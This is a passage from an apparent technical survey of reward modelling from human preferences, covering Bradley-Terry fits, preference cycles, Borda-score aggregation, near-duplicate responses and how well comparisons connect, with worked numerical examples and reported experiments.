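- car 2 over car 4: 8/8, because the difference in fuel economy is 12

If each car had a single score, the first two probabilities would mean that the gap between cars 1 and 2 exceeds the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both sides shows that the gap between cars 1 and 3 would have to exceed the gap between cars 2 and 4. But buyers prefer 2 to 4 more reliably than they prefer 1 to 3. The buyers consider two qualities, and which one decides their choice depends on the pair. Annotators could plausibly do the same with text, for instance by choosing on style unless one response contains an obvious error.

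The misfit can be large. Shah and colleagues prove that for any set of four or more items, some strongly transitive preferences differ from every single-score model by at least a fixed constant in mean squared distance, whatever non-decreasing curve the model uses. They also prove that dropping the single score requires little extra data, because the best possible estimator for strongly transitive preferences has nearly the same error rate as the best one for a single-score model. However, this estimator has to search over all orderings of the items, which is impractical for more than a few items.

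### Pooling annotators

A preference probability is an average over annotators, and this alone can take the preferences outside the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that half the annotators give responses A, B and C the rewards 3, 0 and −3, while the other half are indifferent and choose at random. Each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The results for the whole group are:

| Pair | Opinionated half | Indifferent half | All annotators |
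|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.726 |
| B over C | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.726 |
| A over C | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.749 |

Given the first two rows, a single Bradley-Terry model would have to assign a probability of 0.876 to preferring A over C. The group's probability can't be that high, because half the group is indifferent, which keeps every pooled probability below 0.75. The mismatch arises because the cycle condition applies to log-odds, while pooling averages probabilities, and the logistic function relating the two is nonlinear.

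A natural remedy is to model the groups separately. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies a fixed mix of two types of annotator, each with its own scores. For ten responses, this mixture has 19 free numbers (9 score gaps for each type, plus the proportion), compared with 9 for a single reward. *MiCRo* (2025) allows more groups and lets their proportions depend on the prompt. The groups are hard to tell apart when the dataset doesn't record who made each choice. Dumoulin and colleagues split their simulated annotator into two people, each with one of the two humps, and found that a single reward function fitted to their pooled choices matched neither person. In this toy problem, the researchers separated the two people without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed in their larger experiment with a language model.

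Even when a reward fits the pooled preferences, it need not be the average of the annotators' own rewards. Halpern and colleagues show that populations with different average rewards can produce the same preference probabilities. For the pair A and B above, the average reward gap is 1.5, but a population in which everyone has a gap of 0.98 would also prefer A to B with probability 0.726. With only two responses there is no cycle condition to violate, so a reward model recovers this probability exactly in both cases but can't distinguish the two populations.

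One person with one consistent set of values can also violate the cycle condition. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* notes that the usual interpretation assumes annotator noise has the same logistic distribution for all prompts and responses. Xing replaces this assumption with a model in which the log-odds are the true reward gap times an attention factor, plus a default tendency. The attention factor is small when the difference between two responses is hard to notice. Suppose an annotator's rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the attention factor is 1 for A against B and for B against C. Suppose also that A and C look similar and differ mainly in a factual error that takes effort to find, so the factor for that pair is 0.5. Every pair then has log-odds of 1 and a probability of 0.73, the same pattern as in the noisy sorting example.

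If the attention factor is the same for every pair, it only rescales the rewards and doesn't worsen the fit. A default tendency, such as a liking for longer answers, can also be represented if it is a difference between two scores. The learned reward is then the scaled true reward plus the score for length, so training recovers the preference probabilities but not the true reward.

Pooling can also produce true cycles. If three equal groups rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, but the group has no favourite, since for every response there is another that most people prefer. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 2.08 rather than the zero that scalar rewards require, and no set of rewards can reproduce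 even the majority's choice on all three pairs. Maximum likelihood still returns the reward function with the smallest average KL divergence from the annotators' choices.

### Winners and losers drawn independently

Pukdee and colleagues state the requirement in terms of the triples in a dataset. Let P(x, y, y′) again be the probability of a triple in which y is the winner and y′ the loser. The preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model if and only if there is a positive function h such that

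P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that occurs. The left side is the odds that y beats y′, and how often annotators see the pair cancels out. So h is just the exponential of the reward, or the "strength" in Bradley and Terry's original form. The condition is equivalent to the cycle condition, because the ratios on the right multiply to 1 around any cycle.

This form is useful because it identifies a way of producing data that always satisfies the model. Suppose that for each prompt someone draws the winner from a distribution p₊ and, independently, the loser from a distribution p₋. Then

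P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = p₊(y) p₋(y′) / [p₊(y′) p₋(y)],

where p₊ and p₋ both depend on the prompt. This has the required form with h = p₊/p₋, so the reward is log(p₊/p₋). For example, let p₊ give A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let p₋ give them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The odds of A over B are 2.5, the odds of B over C are 2.5, and the odds of A over C are 6.25, which is 2.5 squared.

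Pukdee and colleagues note that developers can make the Bradley-Terry model hold by taking the winners from a "good" generator and the losers from a "bad" one. The reward then measures how much more likely the good generator is than the bad one to write a given text, and no person has compared the two responses. If the good generator uses more bullet points, bullet points will earn a higher reward whether or not readers like them. The Bradley-Terry model fits such data perfectly, so a good fit is little evidence that the reward reflects human preferences.

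In ordinary annotation, the winner and the loser are dependent because the annotator chooses between two given responses. If the loser is excellent, the winner is probably excellent too, since the annotator preferred it. This dependence arises even when annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so independence is sufficient for the model but not necessary.

Pukdee and colleagues prove a weak converse. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, some process with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities. They construct one by drawing losers from any distribution that covers all the responses, and winners from the same distribution reweighted by exp r. There are infinitely many such processes, and the real data need not have come from anything like them.

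This matters for datasets in which someone writes the winner by editing the loser. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for such data because the two responses are strongly dependent. The warning is sensible, but ordinary annotation shows that dependence alone doesn't establish the problem. If each original appears in only one pair, with its own edit, the comparisons contain no cycles and a reward function can agree with all of them. Cycles can arise when people edit texts that are themselves edits. Suppose one editor shortens A to make B, another adds a caveat to B to make C, and a third makes C chattier and drops the caveat, which brings back A. The dataset then records B as better than A, C as better than B, and A as better than C. No reward function agrees with all three comparisons, even though each edit may have been an improvement by its editor's standards.

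Pukdee and colleagues suggest testing whether winners and losers are independent, though they concede that this may be difficult for high-dimensional data such as text. Checking the cycle condition is more informative, because a violation rules out the Bradley-Terry model, whereas a failure of independence doesn't. But the check needs a cycle of pairs with enough labels on each pair to estimate its preference probability.

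### Models that read both responses

A model that reads both responses together doesn't have to score either one. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a language model to read a text and two summaries and predict which summary an annotator would choose. Such a model can give every pair its own probability, so it can represent both the 0.8 triangle and Condorcet cycles. The link between the loss and the KL divergence still holds, because its derivation used only each pair's predicted probability, not the Bradley-Terry formula. With enough capacity and data, maximum likelihood therefore recovers the preference probabilities of the compared pairs without requiring a cycle condition.

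Munos and colleagues add that a pairwise model is less sensitive to which responses the training data contain. A reward model that can't fit every pair must trade off errors between pairs, and the trade-off depends on how often each pair occurs. A pairwise model avoids this trade-off. The advantage disappears in the realisable case, where a reward model can fit every pair.

The extra freedom has drawbacks. Scoring ten responses takes ten runs of a reward model, but comparing every pair of them takes 45 runs of a pairwise model. The order of the responses in the input also affects the prediction, so the probabilities of "A over B" and "B over A" may not sum to 1. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) reports that shuffling the order during training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Averaging over both orders would remove it but would double the number of runs.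 Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference between A and C can be calculated from comparisons of each with B. A pairwise model has no such rule and must rely on what its network has learned about similar texts. If preferences nearly follow the Bradley-Terry model, a pairwise model wastes information by discarding the rule.

Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise, in which the network reads each response separately but returns a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version each response gets two numbers, (u, v), and the log-odds that annotators prefer response i to response j are

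uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ.

Swapping the responses flips the sign of the expression, so the two probabilities sum to 1. If v is 1 for every response, the expression reduces to uᵢ − uⱼ, which gives the Bradley-Terry model with u as the reward.

With a second number, each response can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. The log-odds that annotators prefer one response to another are the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Suppose A, B and C are at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, each with length 1.27. The sines of 60 and 120 degrees are equal, so all three log-odds are about 1.39, and annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C with probability 0.8 each. This is the triangle that no scalar reward could represent. Moving B to 120 degrees and C to 240 degrees produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8.

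Larger sets of responses may need more numbers. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k numbers per response are enough to represent any log-odds among k responses. Their experiments used between two and eight numbers per response, so the theorem guarantees full generality only for small sets. The method still needs only one run of the network per response.

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on cyclic preferences constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The model got every comparison right on all four test sets, while a Bradley-Terry model with the same base network got 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. If each cycle contributes its three pairs equally, a scalar reward can get at most two of them right, or 67%. Three of the four Bradley-Terry results are close to that maximum, so Zhang and colleagues somewhat understate them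 by likening the model's performance to random guessing. The experiment shows that their own model can represent cyclic preferences, but because the cycles were artificial, it doesn't measure how often people's preferences are cyclic.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Greater expressivity probably doesn't explain these gains. Each test item involves picking the better of two responses to a prompt, and a scalar reward can rank any number of such pairs correctly as long as the preferences don't form cycles. The extra numbers may just make the model easier to train.

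### Choosing responses without a reward

Without a single reward, reinforcement learning has no obvious objective to maximise. One could score each response by how often annotators would prefer it to those of a fixed opponent, but the scores would then depend on the choice of opponent. Munos and colleagues instead look for a language model whose responses annotators prefer at least half the time to those of any other language model. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two language models compete for the annotators' preference. Such an equilibrium always exists if the set of responses is finite, though it may require choosing at random between several responses. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to voting theory, where it is called a "maximal lottery". If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it, so in the 0.8 triangle it would pick A.

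Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three groups of annotators. One group always prefers B to A, another always prefers A to C, and the third always prefers C to B. Each group chooses at random on the other pairs. If the groups are equal in size, the preferences form a cycle and the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. If the shares are 30%, 35% and 35%, the equilibrium shifts slightly, to 35% A, 35% B and 30% C. A Bradley-Terry model would give A the highest reward, and a language model that maximised this reward with no KL penalty would always answer A. If the first group were slightly larger than the others, the language model would always answer B.

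Munos and colleagues consider the mixed answer better aligned with a diverse population. It is more stable, but whichever answer a user gets, most annotators would have preferred one of the others. This is unavoidable when preferences form a cycle, so choosing between the two methods partly means deciding how to treat disagreement.

The practical benefits are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues trained language models with their method and with Bradley-Terry rewards, and had GPT-4-turbo judge the answers. After three rounds of training, their method had the higher win rate in all four settings (45.6% against 42.1% in one of them), but its answers were also longer in all four. The length-corrected win rate was higher for Bradley-Terry rewards in every setting (40.0% against 36.1% in the same example).

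## What the fit converges to when no reward matches the preferences

Most developers fit a scalar reward without knowing whether their annotators' preferences satisfy the cycle condition. If the preferences violate it, the fitted model still converges as data grow. It converges to the preferences closest to the annotators' that the Bradley-Terry model can express, where distance is KL divergence averaged over the comparison distribution. Pukdee and colleagues call this a KL projection.

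*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example with three options, which we can treat as responses to one prompt. Annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.6, A to C with probability 0.6, and B to C with probability 0.9. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A looks like the best response. No rewards match all three probabilities, because the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A would have to sum to zero, and they sum to 2.20. Rewards that matched A's two comparisons exactly would give B and C the same reward, 0.41 below A's. The model would then predict an even split between B and C, although annotators choose B 90% of the time, and its average KL divergence over the three pairs would be 0.123.

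If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best rewards are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. These rewards bring the average divergence down to 0.048.

| Pair | True probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.464 |
| A over C | 0.6 | 0.736 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 0.764 |

The fitted model ranks B above A and predicts that most annotators prefer B, but 60% prefer A. More labels wouldn't help, because the calculation assumes unlimited data. A larger network wouldn't help either, because every response already has its own reward.

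### Predicted wins equal true wins

To see why B comes out on top, we need the derivative of the loss. For one pair, the derivative with respect to the reward gap is the predicted probability minus the true one. The reward of a response y enters the loss through every pair that contains y, so its derivative adds up these differences:

∂L/∂r(x, y) = Σ c(x, {y, y′}) · [σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) − p(y ≻ y′ | x)],

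where the sum runs over the other responses y′ and c is the comparison distribution. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

Σ c(x, {y, y′}) · σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = Σ c(x, {y, y′}) · p(y ≻ y′ | x).

If we multiply both sides by the number of comparisons, the left side becomes the number of wins that the model predicts for y, and the right side becomes the number that y actually gets. With the best-fitting rewards, the model therefore predicts the right number of wins for every response. Because the loss is convex in the rewards, any rewards that satisfy these equations also minimise it.

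With one comparison of each pair, A wins 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 times on average, B wins 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 times and C wins 0.5 times. The predictions in the table add up to the same totals. For example, A's are 0.464 + 0.736 = 1.2. B has more wins than A, even though it loses to A more often than not, because it beats C 90% of the time.

Once the comparison distribution is fixed, the labels affect the fit only through each response's total number of wins. If two populations produce the same totals, they get the same rewards, even if they disagree about every pair. A population with exactly the preference probabilities in the right-hand column would produce the same reward model as the population in the example.

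The true probability exceeds the predicted one by 0.136 for A over B, B over C, and C over A (for the last, 0.4 against 0.264). The annotators' preferences are therefore a Bradley-Terry model plus a cycle of strength 0.136. The cycle raises each response's probability of beating one rival by 0.136 and lowers its probability of beating the other by the same amount. Each response's total wins stay the same, so the fit removes the cycle.

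All of this assumes that training can set the reward of each response separately. When the reward is a linear model on fixed features, the fit satisfies one equation for each feature instead of one for each response. If one of the features is length, the fitted model correctly predicts the average length of the winning responses, but it may predict too many or too few wins for any particular response.

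### A simulation with a known target

Pukdee and colleagues used such cycles to test whether real training runs behave this way. They began with the simulated Bradley-Terry annotators described earlier, who compared 16 responses. For each prompt, they picked up to 20 triangles of responses and shifted the preference probabilities around each triangle in a random direction. The shifted preferences no longer followed the Bradley-Terry model, but every response's wins were unchanged, so the original rewards were still the best fit. The team trained neural networks on samples from the original and shifted preferences and averaged the errors over five runs.

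| Training triples | Reward error, Bradley-Terry data | Reward error, shifted data | Probability error, Bradley-Terry data | Probability error, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The reward errors (root-mean-square distances from the original rewards) shrink similarly for both kinds of data. The final reward error is lower for the shifted data, but the gap is small relative to the variation between runs. With 131,072 triples, however, the probability error (the average absolute difference from the annotators' true preference probabilities) is 0.066 for the shifted data and 0.028 for the Bradley-Terry data. A developer who checked only whether the rewards had settled would see no problem with either kind of data.

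Part of the 0.066 error is ordinary estimation error that more data would remove, since the error was 0.072 with a quarter as many triples and was still falling. The rest comes from the shifts and would remain however much data we added. Its size depends on how large the researchers made the shifts, so we can't use the experiment to estimate the error for human preferences. The form of the shifts does apply more generally, though. By the win-matching condition, the gaps between true and fitted probabilities cancel for each response when weighted by how often annotators compare each pair. Any preferences with a best-fitting Bradley-Terry model therefore consist of that model's probabilities plus circulating differences of this kind.

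### Ranking by Borda score

When annotators compare all pairs equally often, a response's number of wins is proportional to its Borda score, which is its average probability of being preferred to the other responses. In the example, the Borda scores are 0.60 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.25 for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda score.

The proof uses the win-matching condition. Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. This is the number of wins the model would predict for a response with reward t if it were compared once with each response. For any response y, f(r(y)) equals y's true number of wins plus one half, because y's comparison with itself counts as half a win. The function f is the same for every response and increases with t, so a response has a higher reward if and only if it has more wins. In the example, f equals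 1.7 at A's reward, 1.8 at B's and 1.0 at C's.

The theorem makes no assumption about how annotators choose, but it does assume that:

- the data are unlimited;
- developers draw the pairs uniformly at random;
- the set of responses is finite;
- the reward function can assign any number to any response;
- the loss has a minimum, or developers add a penalty on squared rewards, which guarantees one.

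The penalty keeps the reward of a response that always wins from growing without limit. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* shows that the penalty changes the win-matching condition so that a response's true win rate equals its predicted win rate plus a multiple of its reward. The penalised model therefore slightly underestimates how often high-reward responses win and overestimates how often low-reward ones do, but it still ranks responses by Borda score.

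The result is old. Halpern and colleagues trace the win-matching equation to Zermelo's original paper of 1929, although he and several later authors assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true. Without that assumption, it becomes a statement about voting. In the voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. The preferences in the example could come from three groups of annotators who always choose the response they value more:

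| Share of annotators | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

A gets two points from 60% of the annotators and none from the rest, an average of 1.2. B gets two points from 30% and one point from everyone else, an average of 1.3. C averages 0.5. These averages equal the numbers of wins given earlier, so fitting a reward model ranks A, B and C as a Borda election would.

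### How the choice of comparisons changes the answer

Because no reward function fits every pair in the example, the fitted rewards depend on how often annotators see each pair. Suppose they see A and B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, while A still wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C. The best-fitting rewards are then about 1.27 for A, 0.94 for B and 0 for C, so A now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. The predicted probability for A over B is 0.582, close to the true 0.6, but the errors on the other two pairs rise from 0.136 to 0.181. A and B tie when annotators see their pair 1.5 times as often as each of the others, and A ranks first at any higher ratio.

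Each fit is the best scalar summary for its own mix of comparisons, so neither is more correct than the other. Two teams with unlimited data from the same annotators could therefore train reward models that disagree about which response is best if they used different mixes of comparisons.

Halpern and colleagues state a version of the Borda theorem that covers many of these cases. If developers draw both responses independently from some distribution, the fitted rewards follow a weighted Borda score. A response's score is the probability that annotators prefer it to one drawn from that distribution, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. A language model that writes A and B each ten times as often as C produces the ten-to-one pattern above. The weighted scores are then 0.55 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.26 for C.

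When both responses come from one language model, the reward therefore ranks a response by how often it is preferred to what that model tends to write. If the developers retrain the model and collect new comparisons, the competing responses change, so the ranking can change too.

If pairs are chosen in other ways, the fitted rewards may not rank responses by win rate. Suppose annotators compare A with B and B with C equally often but never compare A with C. If A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 65%, the fitted reward for A is still 0.41 higher than for B, because half of B's comparisons were against the weak response C and the fit adjusts for the strength of each opponent. The predicted number of wins for each response still matches the true number.

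### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce the same answer in many wordings. Suppose the candidates for a prompt are ten paraphrases of A, ten of B and a single version of C, and developers draw pairs of texts uniformly. There are 100 ways to pair an A with a B, but only 10 to pair an A with C and 10 to pair a B with C. If annotators don't care about wording, the rewards are the same as when A is compared with B ten times as often as either is compared with C. A therefore ranks first, whereas B would rank first if there were one version of each answer.

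*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* calls such near-duplicates approximate clones and requires that adding one barely change the rewards. It uses three groups of annotators with conflicting rankings to prove that standard reward learning fails this requirement. In its example, annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.64, B to C with probability 0.64, and C to A with probability 0.55. A has the highest Borda score. Adding an exact copy of C moves B into first place, because B usually beats the copy and A usually loses to it.

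The paper also proposes a remedy, which weights the loss for each pair of responses. It represents responses as points in a space, with similar texts close together, and gives each response a weight equal to the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response. It then multiplies the loss for a pair by both responses' weights. In one example, three responses sit at corners of a unit square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. After a near-copy of the third response is added, the two similar responses have weights of 0.025 and 0.395, while the other two weights change only to 0.34 and 0.24. The paper proves that this weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if annotators' rewards change smoothly from one point to the next.

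The paper on this method includes a case study in which GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A standard reward model gave the highest average reward to descriptions of romance, but to descriptions of art once the researchers added near-duplicates to the data. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards with and without the near-duplicates. The researchers built the data to bring out the problem, and the paper makes no claim about how often near-duplicates distort real datasets.

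The remedy also depends on choices that the data can't settle. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers still have to decide which texts count as close and what space of responses to weigh them against. An odd answer with no near neighbours gets a large weight, even if a language model would never write it. The weighted method thus replaces one comparison distribution with another, though developers can choose the new one deliberately.

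### Information the reward model doesn't see

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for any information that affects annotators' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. In the example, the hidden context is the group an annotator belongs to. It could also be the annotator's instructions, something only the annotator knew, or a passing mood. The pooled preference probabilities average over all of these, and fitting a single reward then combines the annotators' preferences by Borda score.

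One experiment tested the theory on options that were numbers between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number. Options above 0.8 were worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability, so the options with the highest average value were those close to 1. But half the time an option such as 0.9 ranks near the top, and the other half it ranks at the bottom, which gives it a Borda score of about 0.5. The option 0.79, whose value is certain, scores about 0.89. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores.

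They also studied a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts in the two parts were so different that a reward model could predict the standard from the prompt, so the context wasn't hidden. To hide it, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then tested reward models on 187 jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher on 3.7% of the jailbreaks, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

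The researchers attribute the last figure to Borda-style aggregation, but the theorem doesn't quite apply here because each prompt in the dataset has only two responses. In that case, the response that most annotators prefer has the higher Borda score, and freely chosen rewards could match the preference probability of every pair. Any further mixing of the two standards has to come from how the network generalises across prompts. The experiment does show that a single reward blends standards when the input doesn't reveal which one applies.

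As an alternative, they trained models to predict a distribution of values for each response instead of one number. A harmful but helpful answer gets a wide distribution because the two standards disagree about it. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their distributions cut the rate of harmful choices to 13.4% for one version of the method. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on both standards.

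### Why infinite data don't reveal the average reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues identify a case in which the fitted rewards rank responses by the average of the annotators' own rewards. They assume that each annotator's reward for a response is the population average plus a deviation, and that the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every response. They also assume a mild condition on that distribution. The example violates the assumption of a shared distribution because opinions of A vary far more than opinions of B, and the fit ranks A second even though A has by far the highest average reward.

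A better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem in general, because populations with different average rewards can produce the same preference probabilities. In another of their examples, everyone values one response at 0. Half the annotators value the other response at 3 and the rest value it at −1, for an average of 1. If the values were 1 and −3 instead, the average would be −1. If annotators always choose the response they value more, they split evenly in both cases, so no method that uses only the pooled choices can determine which response is better on average.

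*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* shows that the error can be arbitrarily large, even with two responses, two equal groups of annotators and unlimited data. In one population, everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of 0 for A and 0.69 for B, so annotators choose A one third of the time. In another, half the annotators give B a reward of 6.91 and almost never choose A, while the other half give B a reward of −0.69 and choose A two thirds of the time. Overall, annotators again choose A one third of the time, but the average reward for B is 3.11. Raising 6.91 further would hardly change the choices, since that group already picks B almost every time, but it could raise the average without limit.

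A reward model recovers the preference probability of one third exactly in both cases. It fails only at the harder goal of recovering the average reward.

More informative data can help identify the groups. The paper notes that its result doesn't rule this out when there are many responses. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that, for rewards that are linear in known features and under mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the mix of annotators. A single comparison from each can't distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split evenly between strong opposing views, but two linked comparisons can, because people with strong views answer consistently.

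### Is Borda a good way to combine preferences?

The Borda score is defensible because it favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others reject. In the example, 40% of annotators rank A last, but nobody ranks B last. For a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer, B may well be the better choice. If each annotator has a consistent ranking and everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response also gets the higher score. The Borda score exists even when the majority preferences form a cycle.

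The Borda score also limits the influence of people with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each annotator's value for a response with the share of responses that the annotator values less. Someone who values A at 10,000 therefore has no more influence than someone who values it at 10. They see this as both an advantage and a drawback. In their example, a chatbot advises high-school students on applying to college, and most of its users have well-off parents. Information about grants for low-income students is a slight nuisance to these users and extremely valuable to the minority, but the fitted reward favours leaving it out.

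Whether B is a mistake in the running example depends on values that the comparisons don't measure. With the values in the table, A's average value is more than twice B's. But if the 60% who like A valued it at 3.5 instead of 10, every annotator would make the same choices, and the averages would be 2.1 for A and 2.8 for B, so the Borda winner would also be the best response on average.

C's effect on the contest between A and B is harder to defend. Without C, A wins 60% to 40%. Adding C puts B ahead, though hardly anyone considers C the best response. This also gives annotators a reason to lie. A's supporters prefer B to C, but they can hurt B by claiming the opposite. If just over a sixth of them did so consistently, B's total would fall below A's 1.2 wins and A would rank first. Strategic voting is possible under every non-dictatorial rule that picks a single winner from three or more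 candidates, not just Borda. Still, paid annotators may have little reason to vote strategically, whereas users with a stake in a chatbot's answers might.

Halpern and colleagues add the classic complaint that Borda favours bland compromises over distinctive answers, and they review a theorem on how much value it can lose. Suppose each annotator's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their choices follow a Bradley-Terry model in which a factor η multiplies the reward gaps. The loss is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward of the chosen responses. For large η, this ratio is at least about η if a language model always gives the Borda winner, but only about η/2 for the maximal lottery, the randomised choice that Munos and colleagues aim for. No rule that sees only one comparison per annotator can do better than about η/2. These are worst-case results, so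 they are weak evidence about typical prompts.

Developers can also change the voting rule without noticing. Many collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority's labels as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a reward to such data ranks responses by how many others each one beats in a majority vote, a method voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats two others, B beats one and C beats none. Discarding the minority's labels would therefore put A first, even with the same annotators and pairs.

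## Which comparisons the data must contain

The mix of comparisons affects the fitted rewards when no reward function matches the annotators' preferences. The mix matters much less when one does, but the comparisons must still link the responses whose preference probabilities we want to know, and whether a comparison enters the dataset must not depend on which response won.

### Separate groups of responses

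Suppose A, B, C and D are responses to the same prompt, and annotators compare only A with B and C with D. They prefer A to B with probability 0.7, and C to D with the same probability. By the KL identity, the population loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by 0.85 and C's exceeds D's by 0.85. Rewards of 0.85, 0, 0.85 and 0 for A, B, C and D achieve this, but so do 0.85, 0, 3.85 and 3. The first set predicts an even split between A and C, while the second predicts that 95% of annotators prefer C. Adding any constant to the rewards of C and D leaves the loss unchanged, so the predicted probability for A over C can be anything between 0 and 1, however many labels of these two pairs we collect.

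If annotators also compare B with C and split evenly, B and C must have equal rewards, so the probability of preferring A to C must be 0.7, the same as for A over B. Connected comparisons, which link every pair of responses through a chain of compared pairs, determine every reward gap and therefore every preference probability.

This inference relies on the Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier triangle with three preference probabilities of 0.8, a model fitted only to A against B and B against C would wrongly predict a probability of 0.941 that A is preferred to C, and the error would be undetectable from those data.

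Different prompts also form separate groups, so each prompt's rewards have their own free constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this is a problem when developers combine several reward models, because the median or minimum of the rewards is meaningless if the models have different constants. They therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls their average towards zero.

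The gaps within a prompt are a bigger problem. Many datasets contain only two responses per prompt, so the labels for that prompt don't constrain the score of a third response. Yet developers train reward models to score new responses.

### What the network fills in

A reward model can score a new response because it computes rewards from features that many responses share. Suppose the four responses differ only in length and in whether they cite a source:

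- A has 100 words and cites a source.
- B has 100 words and no source.
- C has 200 words and no source.
- D has 300 words and no source.

Annotators again prefer A to B and C to D, each with probability 0.7. If the reward is a weight for citing a source plus a weight for every hundred words, the first comparison sets the source weight at 0.85 and the second sets the length weight at −0.85. A's reward then exceeds C's by 1.69, which gives a preference probability of 0.845. The features therefore determine the preference between A and C, even though no chain of comparisons connects them.

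If the reward instead depends on the logarithm of the length, the model still fits both comparisons exactly, but it predicts 0.91 for A over C, because going from 100 to 200 words is a bigger step on a logarithmic scale than going from 200 to 300. If the model also has a weight for tone, and A and B share one tone while C and D share another, the probability is undetermined again. All three models reach the lowest possible loss, and more labels for the same pairs couldn't distinguish them, so the prediction for A over C comes from the choice of model class.

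A neural network gets many of its features from pretraining, when the underlying language model learns from large amounts of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models trained from two language models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, with identical comparisons and settings. Each reward model scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based model to words about relationships. The original language models differed in the same way.

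The difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models was largest early in training, and it narrowed but didn't disappear after about 77,000 pairs. In runs on another dataset, overcoming it seemed to take roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even with that many, reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both. Since extra data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, at least part of it came from limited data rather than a permanent gap in coverage. One-word answers are probably rare in preference data, so the choice of language model may matter less for ordinary responses.

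### Measuring how well the comparisons connect

Comparisons can be connected but only barely. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with what they call the connectivity degree. Take two reward functions f and g from the model class, and write Δf and Δg for the reward gaps they assign to a pair. The connectivity degree is the smallest value that any choice of f and g can give to the ratio

λ = E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g).

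The numerator is an average over the comparison distribution. The denominator is the variance of f − g among the responses to a prompt in some test distribution, averaged over prompts. When λ is small, two reward functions can nearly agree on all the compared pairs and still disagree widely on the responses that developers care about. In the example with two separate pairs, f and g could be equal on A and B but differ by a constant on C and D, which would make both the numerator and λ zero.

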